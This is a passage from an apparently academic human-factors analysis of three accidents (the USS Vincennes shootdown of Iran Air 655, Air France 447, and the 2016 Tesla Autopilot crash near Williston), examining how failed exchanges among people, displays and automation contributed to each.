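The AAIB recommended joint emergency exercises for pilots and cabin crew to improve communication between the flight deck and the cabin. Cabin crew would learn to give the pilots a timely summary of what they had seen and heard, and pilots would learn to ask for one in simulator sessions where the instructor played the cabin crew.

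## USS Vincennes, 1988: correct radar data and a false report

Crew members on the USS Vincennes told their captain that an approaching aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. It was Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled service to Dubai, and it climbed steadily until the ship's missiles hit it. Unlike the people at Kegworth who saw the flames but did not tell the pilots, the Vincennes crew gave their captain a lot of information, quickly and repeatedly, but got two of the most important facts wrong.

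The ship's computers recorded what the radar detected and what many of the crew did at their consoles, so Fogarty (1988) could compare the recordings with the crew's testimony almost minute by minute in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*.

### Aegis and the combat information centre

The cruiser Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis tracks many ships and aircraft at once, gives each one a four-digit track number and shares the data with other ships by radio. It does not identify types of aircraft. The radar operators could not tell an airliner from a fighter by size, so they had to judge from the aircraft's behaviour, its radio replies and the code its transponder sent in answer to a radar query.

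The crew did this work in the combat information centre. Captain Will Rogers III sat in front of large screens that displayed each track as a symbol on a map. The crew could attach a short label to a symbol, but the screens could not show altitude. Someone had to select the track at a console and read its altitude from a small text display, which also gave speed, course and range.

The captain's air adviser sat on his left. An air coordinator, an identification supervisor and an information coordinator sat elsewhere in the room, in a group of seats known as "air alley". The air coordinator would normally have directed air defence, but Rogers had moved most of that job to the adviser, who was more experienced. The adviser also had to report by radio to the task force commander about both the air and surface action.

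Reports reached the captain's group over an internal voice circuit intended for a few senior posts. So many other people had joined it that the sound got worse, and the crew had to switch between it and another circuit.

At 10.13 am local time, the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at its helicopter. The Airbus took off at 10.17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. At 10.20 one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat from the air.

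### How the airliner became an F-14

Throughout the flight, the airliner's transponder sent code 6760 in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. At about 10.20, the identification supervisor saw a different code, 1100 in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. Naval intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 to all stations.

The code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor's indicator queried transponders in a chosen area and did not automatically follow a moving track. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the indicator kept querying the area around the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked there could have replied. Aegis's main computers, which match each reply to a track, recorded only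 6760 for the airliner. The information coordinator queried the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply, but remained convinced that it was an F-14.

Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens. The air adviser told the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was inbound, and at 10.21 said the ship intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned it first. He had no usable live data link to check the identification. Within about a minute, the crew was no longer using the supervisor's word "possible".

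The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. Some crew members remembered hearing about a fighter at 10.17, before the supervisor reported the Mode II code. They may have misremembered the time, or someone may have suggested a fighter before there was any transponder evidence for one.

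There was also evidence that the aircraft was civilian. The identification supervisor consulted a timetable that included flight 655, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that the check failed partly because of poor light and a difference in time zones. At 10.21 an officer who had seen the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and told the captain and the air adviser that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

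About 18 miles away, two crew members on the frigate USS Sides thought the aircraft was the regular Iranian airliner. They said they had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember it. The captain of the Sides also judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention to another one. Fogarty's published timeline records no message passing either judgement to the Vincennes, although the Vincennes had taken tactical control of the Sides by then.

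### How a climb became a descent

The table compares the altitudes that Aegis recorded with what the crew broadcast at the time or remembered afterwards.

| Local time | Range in nautical miles | Recorded altitude in feet | What the crew broadcast or remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.21 | 29 | 7,000 | Radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 7,000 feet. |
| 10.22 | 25 to 20 | 8,400, rising to 10,000 | A warning gave 10,000 feet. One operator remembered reporting a descent, without giving a track number. |
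| 10.23 | 15 | 11,000 | The information coordinator remembered 11,000 feet. Another operator remembered 7,700. |
| 10.24 | 12 to 10 | 12,370, rising to 12,950 | The information coordinator remembered reporting a falling altitude. Others remembered 6,000 to 8,000 feet. |
| 10.24, at impact | 8 | 13,500 | Several crew members remembered 7,000 to 7,800 feet. |

Fogarty found that the captain received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The information coordinator then began calling out updates whenever the circuit was free, because he feared the fight with the gunboats was distracting the senior officers, and by the end he was shouting. The air adviser did not look at the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing, before he passed on the reports that it was descending. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. Rogers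 did not usually read his own console either, because he considered the operators better trained to do it.

Meanwhile, the ship was broadcasting correct altitudes to the aircraft. The operator who gave the warnings on the military distress frequency was also the one who remembered reporting a descent between 25 and 20 miles. At about that time, his warnings gave a higher altitude than they had a minute earlier.

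Fogarty suggested, among other possibilities, that the information coordinator had called out only the range and listeners had taken it for altitude, or that he had confused the two numbers on his display. The coordinator's recollection fits this. He remembered an altitude of 11,000 feet from 15 miles to 11 miles, then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. At 11 and 10 miles, the altitude he remembered is the range with three zeros added. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is what such a confusion would produce.

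This does not explain why several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. Others may have made the same mistake, in which case their testimony is poor evidence of what they saw before the captain fired.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the computer data. Earlier, when the aircraft was 20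 miles away, Rogers's air adviser had wanted to fire, but Rogers held back, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

### Two aircraft with the number 4474

Rogers later offered another explanation, which *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) examined using Fogarty's data. The Vincennes had first given the airliner the track number 4474, while the Sides had given it 4131. When Aegis matched the two tracks, it kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting anyone. Another American ship then assigned 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers said he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. A crew member typed in the old number and read out the A-6's data, which showed a fast aircraft descending.

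The recordings support part of this account. At 10.22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. That track was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, while the airliner was less than 30 miles away at about 360 knots, so a second aircraft did have the number 4474. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out a mix-up over 4474.

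The swap could explain an isolated false report at around 20 miles, but it explains the later series of falling altitudes less convincingly. The information coordinator, the main source of those reports, remembered the airliner's number changing while it was still more than 30 miles away. He also remembered its correct altitude at 15 miles. The Naval History and Heritage Command nevertheless treats the mix-up as established. The recordings are not enough to resolve the question, partly because they do not show what Rogers and his two senior officers did at their own consoles.

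### Stress, displays and the fight with the gunboats

Fogarty asked a Navy medical team to help explain why the testimony differed from the recordings. The resulting explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts information to fit an expected course of events. Once the information coordinator was sure that the aircraft was an attacking F-14, he expected it to descend. In terms of the perceptual cycle, his schema for an attack was active, and the altitude on his display did not change it.

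Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, points to a difficulty with this explanation. According to Rogers's memoir, a draft of the medical team's report called it "highly implausible" that five or more people would misread their displays in the same way. But they need not have made the mistake independently. Crowe noted that three others had supported the information coordinator's belief, and that it was unclear whether they had reached it on their own. The three could have heard his reports and later remembered seeing the information themselves.

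Stress soon became the accepted explanation. In October 1988, five psychologists told a House of Representatives panel that the shootdown showed predictable failures of judgement under intense stress, compounded by complex technology. They called for more research, and Congress authorised a Navy programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Roberts objected that the psychologists had relied on Fogarty's report, in which he had written only that stress "may have played a major role". Their testimony therefore added no independent evidence about the crew, but it helped establish his suggestion as a finding. Researchers in the new programme then used the Vincennes as an example of how stress can affect decisions. Roberts's objection is sound, although Roberts had supervised Dotterway's thesis and was not a neutral critic.

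The displays made the crew's errors harder to catch. The mistaken label "F-14" stayed on the large screens in front of the senior officers, while the correct altitude appeared only on the smaller console displays. Those displays showed only the current altitude, so a person had to remember an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder indicator follow a selected track. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

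The team's organisation also removed a check on reports. The air coordinator had become little more than a console operator, and Fogarty reported that the information coordinator thought him weak and had taken on a leading role. The air adviser was too busy with radio duties to assess the aircraft independently. Crowe said that either the air coordinator or the air adviser should confirm important reports, especially any that changed the picture just before the captain had to decide whether to fire.

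Critics of the captain focus more on how the ship got into the fight. The first official accounts said that the Vincennes was rushing to defend a merchant ship in international waters. Roberts, drawing on later reports, writes that there was no such ship and that the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters. In 1992, a *Newsweek* investigation accused the Navy of covering up the actions of an overeager captain. But Crowe held that the Iranian boats had started the fight and that Iran was mainly responsible. The ship's conduct helps explain why the captain was watching gunboats when the crew reported a descent, but it cannot explain why they reported one.

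### When the wrong information moves easily

Dotterway came close to a distributed account by mapping the events as feedback loops. Negative feedback corrects an error, as when a pilot who has drifted off course steers back, while positive feedback makes an error grow. Dotterway found many positive loops on the Vincennes and only one negative loop.

A search found no published analysis of this case in terms of distributed awareness, so the coding below is new. It applies the four kinds of transaction failure to the facts in Fogarty and Dotterway.

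| Exchange | What happened | Transaction failure |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder indicator to identification supervisor | The supervisor attributed a military code to the airliner. | Misunderstood |
| Identification supervisor to all stations | The supervisor announced a possible F-14. | Inappropriate |
| Aegis to console operators | Aegis changed the airliner's track number without an alert. | Absent |
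| USS Sides to USS Vincennes | The Sides apparently did not report that the aircraft looked civilian or harmless. | Absent |
| Information coordinator to captain, through the air adviser | They reported that the aircraft was descending. | Inappropriate |
| USS Vincennes to the airliner | The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing, and the pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency. | Incomplete, and probably absent in effect |

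The officer's remark about a commercial flight fits none of the four kinds. It was timely and correct, and the captain acknowledged it. He may have understood it but given more weight to the evidence for a fighter.

An awareness network would also miss much of what went wrong. It would show "altitude" as a concept in use, linked to the aircraft, the displays and most of the people in the room. Unless the analyst added the values, it would not show that the captain had a different altitude from the computers.

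Better communication between the cabin and the cockpit could have saved the aircraft at Kegworth. The Vincennes had plenty of communication channels, but they spread the errors. Each repetition of the identification made it sound more certain, and reports that may have come from one source could seem to confirm one another. Rogers left the console readings to others, relying on compatible awareness, in which different people hold different information. He therefore had no way to notice that a reading had changed before it reached him.

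The false report kept spreading after the missiles hit. That evening, the Vincennes reported that it had fired on an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared Crowe's first public statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had told the public that the aircraft was between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and diving at more than 500 miles per hour.

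## Air France 447, 2009: failed exchanges among instruments, displays and pilots

On Air France flight 447, the first wrong reading came from the aircraft's speed sensors, whereas the radar on the Vincennes measured the airliner's altitude correctly and people then passed on a wrong one. Ice blocked the speed sensors while the aircraft was cruising normally on autopilot. They were working again about a minute later, but by then the pilots had flown the aircraft into a stall, and they never recovered from it.

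Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down, and bring up the flight recorders. Investigators could then compare what the pilots said with what the aircraft was doing. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, published the official report, *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009*, in 2012, and nearly every later account of the flight relies on it.

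### Speed sensors, control laws and sidesticks

An A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot tubes, probes near the nose that point into the oncoming air. The faster the aircraft flies, the harder the air pushes into the tubes. Computers calculate the speed by comparing that pressure with the pressure of the surrounding air. Heaters keep the tubes free of ice, but at high altitude ice crystals can enter a tube faster than the heater can clear them. The pressure in the tube then drops, and the computer calculates a speed that is far too low. In one BEA example, an A330 flying at 272 knots would show 97.

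The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle produces more lift until the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing. Lift then drops and the aircraft stalls, and the pilots have to lower the nose to recover. An A330 measures its angle of attack but does not display it directly, so pilots must judge it from other instruments and the stall warning.

The pilots steer with sidesticks, which send electrical signals to flight computers. The computers follow rules called control laws to turn those signals into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Under normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stalling angle even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. If the computers can no longer rely on the speed readings, they switch to alternate law, which lacks that protection.

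Each pilot's sidestick is on the outer side of the cockpit, and moving one does not move the other. The Electronic Centralized Aircraft Monitor (ECAM), a display between the pilots, lists faults and the procedures for dealing with them. It has seven lines for messages.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

At about 2.02 am Coordinated Universal Time, the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one on the right was the pilot flying and was also standing in for the captain, although he had fewer flying hours (2,936) than his colleague (6,547). They were flying at 35,000 feet towards a cluster of storms, and at about 2.08 they turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid the echoes on their weather radar.

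At 2.10.05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected soon after. "I have the controls," said the pilot flying. A gust had tipped the aircraft to the right. He moved his stick to the left and back, overcorrected the roll several times, and within ten seconds had raised the nose to 11 degrees. According to a BEA simulation, if he had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

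Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot not flying said, "We've lost the speeds." He read out ECAM messages in no particular order, saw that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying pushed the stick forward several times, which slowed the climb without ending it. Neither started the unreliable airspeed procedure, though all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on it in the 2008–09 training season.

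At 2.10.51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full power and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. At 2.11.37 the pilot not flying took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so.

The captain returned about five seconds later, after the pilot not flying had called him several times. The aircraft was passing 35,000 feet and descending at about 10,000 feet a minute. Its nose was still above the horizon but it was moving steeply downwards, so its angle of attack was more than 40 degrees.

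*Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) recounts that less than a minute before impact, the pilot flying said he had been at "maxi nose-up for a while". The captain answered, "No, no, no, don't climb." The pilot not flying pushed his stick forward, but the aircraft was already below 10,000 feet and the pilot flying was still making nose-up inputs. The aircraft hit the sea at 2.14.28.

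### A stall warning that stopped in the stall

The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a chirping sound and a light. It starts when the highest valid reading of the angle of attack passes a threshold. At cruising speed, the threshold is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle. It is higher at lower speeds, so a false speed reading can affect the warning even when the angle-of-attack sensors are working.

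At the start of the emergency, the stall warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time. The BEA calculated that the second burst should have lasted about two seconds longer and that a third should have followed. All three speed values were probably so low that the computer had raised the warning's angle-of-attack threshold to about 10 degrees. The pilots heard only two brief bursts, which they could easily have dismissed as false alarms.

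The second effect came after the captain returned. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stops. The designers reasoned that the sensors need a strong enough airflow to give a correct reading, and that the warning might otherwise sound when nothing was wrong. On flight 447, the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall, because it was falling so steeply that air no longer flowed properly into the pitot tubes and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots.

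When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the readings became valid and the stall warning started again. Oliver and colleagues suggest that the correct action may therefore have seemed to make things worse. The warning restarted ten times in the last three minutes, and the BEA linked two of the restarts to nose-up inputs by the pilot flying.

But the stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it stopped, so the 60-knot rule cannot explain why the pilots initially failed to react. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests that they may have thought the warnings were false, or taken the shaking of the stalled aircraft as a sign that it was flying too fast. The second explanation fits the actions of the pilot flying. At one point he reduced thrust and extended the speed brakes, and his colleague overruled him.

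Their training may have encouraged this mistake. The BEA explains that pilots learn to regard excessive speed as a grave danger, although drag makes it very hard for a modern airliner to reach a speed that would damage it. In terms of the perceptual cycle, a pilot with an active schema for overspeed would have taken the shaking as support for it.

### Three networks and 15 failed transactions

The first of the three awareness networks that Salmon and colleagues drew ends when the autopilot disconnects. Most of its concepts are routine for a night crossing, such as turbulence, fuel, altitude and radio contact. Six concepts are missing. Four are matters the pilots had not settled among themselves: the pilot flying's worry about the storm belt, a decision on his suggestion to climb above the cloud, instructions for the crossing, and the co-pilots' roles while the captain rested. The other two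 are the freezing of the pitot tubes and the loss of speed information.

The second network is larger and more tangled, which Salmon and colleagues take as a sign that the co-pilots had more information than they could handle. The concepts missing from it include the stall, the control inputs and intentions of the pilot flying, and any relevant procedure on the ECAM.

Air traffic control also received no alert. The aircraft had tried three times to log on to the control centre at Dakar, in Senegal, but the centre's computer had no flight plan for it on the first two attempts and the wrong registration details on the third. If the connection had worked, a controller would have received an alert as the aircraft lost height. The alert could hardly have helped the pilots in the time they had left, but it might have started the search earlier. The first search aircraft took off almost nine hours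 after the crash.

In the third phase, after the captain returns, the network shrinks to warnings and attempts to make sense of them. It lacks the stall, a diagnosis and the pilot flying's inputs until he mentions holding the stick back.

Salmon and colleagues used the networks to compile 15 examples of transactions that contributed to the accident or might have prevented it. Ten were absent, two inappropriate, one incomplete and two misunderstood.

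| Phase | What went wrong | Agents | Transaction failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The captain did not find out how worried the pilot flying was about the storm belt. | Captain, pilot flying | Absent |
| 1 | The co-pilots did not discuss the risk that ice crystals could cost them their speed readings. | Both co-pilots | Absent |
| 1 | The pilots did not define the co-pilots' roles for the captain's rest. | All three pilots | Absent |
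| 1 | The captain left no instructions for crossing the storm belt. | All three pilots | Absent |
| 1 | No display showed that the pitot tubes had frozen. | Pitot tubes, displays, both co-pilots | Absent |
| 1 | The pitot tubes supplied wrong airspeed information. | Pitot tubes, cockpit systems | Inappropriate |
| 2 | The ECAM did not give the reason for the autopilot's disconnection. | ECAM, both co-pilots | Absent |
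| 2 | The ECAM displayed a succession of confusing messages. | ECAM, both co-pilots | Inappropriate |
| 2 | The ECAM did not display a suitable action or procedure. | ECAM, both co-pilots | Absent |
| 2 | The pilot flying did not explain how he meant to stabilise the aircraft. | Both co-pilots | Absent |
| 2 | The co-pilots did not grasp the stall warning. | Stall warning, both co-pilots | Misunderstood |
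| 2 | The pilot not flying did not learn what his colleague was doing with the stick. | Both co-pilots, sidesticks | Absent |
| 3 | Nobody discussed the stall warning. | All three pilots | Absent |
| 3 | The pilots did not fully discuss the sequence of events. | All three pilots | Incomplete |
| 3 | The co-pilots still did not grasp the stall warning. | Stall warning, both co-pilots | Misunderstood |

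### From the pitot tubes to the captain

The emergency began with a failed exchange between machines. The speed reading from one pitot tube fell, and the reading from another fell within about a second. A drop of more than 30 knots in one second is enough to make the flight computers switch to alternate law, which they did, and the autopilot disconnected. No pilot had misread or overlooked anything at this point, so the emergency cannot have started with a loss of awareness by the crew. Some of the pilots' failures in the table came earlier, such as the captain leaving without giving instructions, but they would probably have done no harm if the tubes had stayed clear.

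The computers rejected the false speeds, as their designers intended. However, the ECAM showed the pilots consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but at first nothing that pointed to the speed readings as the cause. Salmon and colleagues code this missing information as an absent transaction. The pilots worked out part of the answer within 11 seconds, but they did not connect it to the right procedure.

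The sidesticks are the clearest example of an absent transaction, because the same information failed to pass both by speech and through the controls. The pilot flying did not say that he was pulling back. His colleague could not easily see his stick, and the uncoupled stick on the left did not move with it. The cockpit gives a spoken "dual input" warning when both pilots use their sticks at once, so there was no such warning while only one was doing so. Better communication between the pilots or a different design could have conveyed the information. The journalist Ross had already argued in the *Telegraph* that the design helped to keep the more experienced pilots from correcting the error.

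The captain objected as soon as he heard the remark about "maxi nose-up", which is good evidence that the hidden information mattered. But the pilots had other information that could have led them to the problem. The pilot not flying had seen that the aircraft was climbing and had said so. The pilot flying replied that they were going down, when they were still going up. None of the 15 examples covers this conversation, although it was the co-pilots' best chance to prevent the stall.

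The incomplete transaction began when the captain entered the cockpit and asked what they were doing. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control, did not understand anything and had tried everything. Their answer was true, but it left out the loss of airspeed readings, the change to alternate law, the nose-up inputs and the stall warning, which stopped within seconds of his arrival. He therefore had to diagnose a stall with the warning silent and without the history his colleagues could have given him.

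### Comparison with the official report

Salmon and colleagues object that the official report emphasises the crew's failure to understand the situation. The BEA's summary of the accident supports them, because five of the six events it lists concern what the pilots did or failed to do. The other event, listed first, concerns the speed sensors.

The rest of the official report is much broader, with separate analyses of pilot training, the ECAM, the flight directors, the stall warning and the French regulator's supervision of Air France. Many of the 41 recommendations dealt with aircraft configuration, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* adds that the investigators criticised the authorities for inspecting Air France less than its smaller rivals. Negroni, in *Pilot Error?*, quotes the head of the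 BEA as saying "this crew and most crews were not prepared to face such an event".

The choice of source material may explain part of the difference. Salmon and colleagues coded pages 167 to 182 of the official report, which retell the flight. The investigators' discussion of training starts on page 182 and their discussion of cockpit design on page 187. Salmon and colleagues therefore reached some of the investigators' conclusions about design from the narrative alone, which counts in favour of the method. But they presented their view as a correction to the investigators, who partly shared it.

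The reanalysis adds to the official summary, where an exchange between two machines can appear only as a technical fault that precedes the crew's errors. The table of transactions lists the pitot tubes, the ECAM and the captain alike as agents, so a reader can see how often a display was involved.

It leaves out two features of the cockpit that the BEA examined in detail. One is the 60-knot rule. If the rule isn't mentioned, coding the third phase's stall warning as "misunderstood" makes the pilots' confusion look less reasonable than it was.

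The other is the flight directors, crossbars on each pilot's main display that show whether to raise or lower the nose. They disappeared when the speed readings differed and reappeared automatically when two readings matched. Soon after the disconnection, they directed a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and later 1,400. Oliver and colleagues calculate that the crossbars were visible for about two minutes in total and directed a climb for at least three-quarters of that time. Nobody knows whether the pilot flying followed them, and under the procedure for unreliable airspeed the crew should have switched them off. Still, by the reanalysis's definition, displaying these directions was an inappropriate transaction, and arguably a more dangerous one than the jumble of ECAM messages. "Flight director" is a concept in the second network but does not appear in the 15 examples.

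### Control and organisational limits

Analysts can also study the accident with STAMP, a model the engineer Nancy Leveson developed to help engineers learn from accidents without stopping at blame. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) quotes Leveson as attributing accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behaviour". The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controllers receive. A companion method, CAST, applies the model to accidents that have already happened.

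For flight 447, an obvious constraint is that the angle of attack must stay below the stall angle. The computers enforced this under normal law, but under alternate law the pilots had to do so without a display of the angle. The speed scale normally has a marker for the stall warning in alternate law, but the marker disappears when the computers reject the speed data. The pilots therefore became responsible for the constraint just as they lost much of the feedback they needed to maintain it. A STAMP analyst would also ask about the airline that trained the pilots, the manufacturer, and the regulators that approved the sensors. None of these higher-level controllers is an agent in the 15 examples.

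Oliver and colleagues give these organisations a much larger role. They combined the official report and the recorder data with a book by an A330 pilot, and looked for points where people or equipment went beyond what they could reliably do. They mainly argue that automation keeps pilots out of dangerous conditions so successfully that pilots get little practice in handling them. Crews rarely fly by hand at high altitude, where small movements of the stick have large effects. When the autopilot disconnects there, they have to fly by hand in unfamiliar conditions while working out what has gone wrong.

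They apply the same idea to decisions made before the flight. Air France captains reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009. The airline raised the problem with Airbus in July 2008, and Airbus replied that pilots should follow the existing procedure and avoid areas where icing was a risk. According to The Daily Beast's *Air France 447 Report*, the European Aviation Safety Agency had known of serious problems with this model of pitot tube for at least two years before the crash.

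By April 2009, Air France had decided to replace the tubes as soon as it could get new ones. Until then, safety depended on crews coping whenever the old tubes froze. Other crews had coped, so this reliance had some basis, but it left little margin for a crew that reacted badly. It explains the pilots' lack of preparation better than the awareness networks do, though the networks are more useful for identifying which facts the pilots lacked once the emergency began.

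### Changes after the accident

The first replacement pitot tubes reached Air France six days before the crash, and the airline soon began fitting them. The aircraft on flight 447 still had the original type. Airbus and Air France also changed pilot training and aircraft systems before the investigation ended, according to the NASA Safety Center's *The Loss of Air France Flight 447* (2012).

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft, and advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. Full stalls were harder to practise. Oliver and colleagues point out that simulators can only imitate an airliner in an extreme position if engineers have data on how it behaves there, and that little such data exists. Simulators also cannot reproduce the fear and surprise of a real emergency.

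The stall warning became the subject of a public dispute in August 2011, when the press reported that investigators had removed a recommendation about it from a draft interim report. The BEA replied on its web page *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France* that the recommendation was premature until specialists had studied how the pilots and the aircraft's systems interacted. It added that the aircraft had reached an angle of attack that nobody encounters, or even considers, in flight tests. In its final report, the BEA did ask the European regulator to review how the warning works at very low measured speeds, and it repeated an earlier request that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display for pilots.

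Airbus's sidesticks did not change after the accident. In 2016, Salmon and colleagues proposed that pilots announce their control inputs and that the cockpit also convey them, for example through feedback in the other pilot's stick. In 2017, Oliver and colleagues still described Airbus cockpits in which one pilot's inputs are not apparent to the other.

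## Williston, 2016: a driver and an Autopilot that both missed the truck

When the computers on Air France 447 rejected the speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots knew they had to fly. The driver of the Tesla that crashed near Williston, Florida, got no such signal. The car's Autopilot did not identify a truck crossing the road ahead and held the speed at 74 miles per hour, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

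### The crash and the driver's job

At 4.36 pm on 7 May 2016, the Tesla was heading east on US Highway 27A, where the speed limit was 65 mph. A tractor-trailer coming the other way turned left across the Tesla's path towards a side road. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and kept going for about 280 metres. The Tesla's driver, a 40-year-old man travelling alone, died. The truck driver was unhurt.

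According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was high behind the car. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. A motorist behind the truck saw the Tesla coming and thought it would need to slow down.

Autopilot kept the car at a set speed and a safe distance from any vehicle ahead, and steered it within its lane. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. At this level the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when the automation cannot handle a situation. This includes hazards the automation has not detected and so cannot warn the driver about.

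The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2017), investigated the crash separately and explained that the car's emergency braking needed the camera and the radar to agree. The camera software recognised vehicles from images of their rear ends, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. A trailer seen from the side fitted neither pattern. None of the dozen manufacturers the regulator asked had designed their emergency braking for crossing traffic.

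### 37 minutes on Autopilot

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car checked that the driver was engaged by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel, and the weight of a hand was enough to produce that force. It detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, and once went nearly six minutes without detecting them.

The car displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times. Six times the driver did not respond within 15 seconds, and a chime sounded. He always touched the wheel before the second, louder chime. His last recorded action was to set the speed to 74 miles per hour, one minute and 51 seconds before the crash.

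Banks and colleagues drew two perceptual cycles from the official data, one for the drive as the designers intended it and one for the drive as it probably happened.

| Stage | What should have happened | What the researchers think happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot comes on | An icon turns from grey to blue. The driver keeps his hands on the wheel and starts monitoring. | The icon turns blue. The driver takes his hands off the wheel and disengages from driving. |
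| The trip continues | The driver watches the road, the display and the car's behaviour. | The driver touches the wheel briefly after each warning. |
| The truck turns | The driver sees the truck and notices that neither the display nor the car is responding to it. | Neither the driver nor Autopilot responds to the truck. |
| The last seconds | The driver takes over and may avoid the crash. | The driver takes no evasive action. |

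The recorded data support most of the right-hand column, but the driver's expectations are an inference. Banks and colleagues point to videos he had posted of himself testing Autopilot. These show a strong interest in what it could do, but not what he thought it would do about a truck crossing the road.

The intended cycle is itself a problem because it has the driver check whether the car has noticed the truck before he takes over. At 74 miles per hour a car covers about 33 metres every second, so a driver who waits to see whether it will brake uses up the distance needed to stop. NHTSA advised drivers never to wait for automatic braking once they see a threat. A fully attentive driver would therefore have to override Autopilot without knowing whether it was about to respond.

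### A warning that the driver obeyed

The driver touched the wheel after each of the seven warnings, so every warning reached him and changed what he did. But the message was about his hands and contained nothing about the road, so it was an incomplete transaction for getting him to watch for hazards.

The car's software also misinterpreted signals from the driver. It treated a touch on the wheel as evidence that the driver was engaged and cancelled the warning, but as the NTSB pointed out, a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Driver and car could repeat this exchange indefinitely, each responding correctly to the signal it received, even if nobody was watching for trucks.

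Autopilot's failure to alert the driver to the truck was also an absent transaction, but Autopilot had nothing to pass on. At Kegworth, a gauge showed the fact the pilots needed, and people in the cabin knew it. At Williston, no agent in the car seems to have registered the truck, so better communication between driver and car in the last few seconds could not have helped.

Better communication about Autopilot's limits before the trip might have helped. Banks and colleagues write that Autopilot gave the driver all the information he needed about the state of the system. The blue icon showed that Autopilot was on, but not which hazards it could handle. BMW's manual for a similar system stated that the car would not slow down for cross traffic. Tesla's manual listed some situations in which the system might miss a vehicle and added that the list was incomplete. A driver who had read all of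 Tesla's manual might still not have known that crossing trucks were a particular weakness.

### From "driver error" to "designer error"

Banks and colleagues argue that the primary cause of the crash may have been a "designer error". The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis used this term for a problem with Flying Fortress bombers in the Second World War. Pilots sometimes retracted the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps. The two controls were next to each other and nearly identical, so pilots were bound to confuse them.

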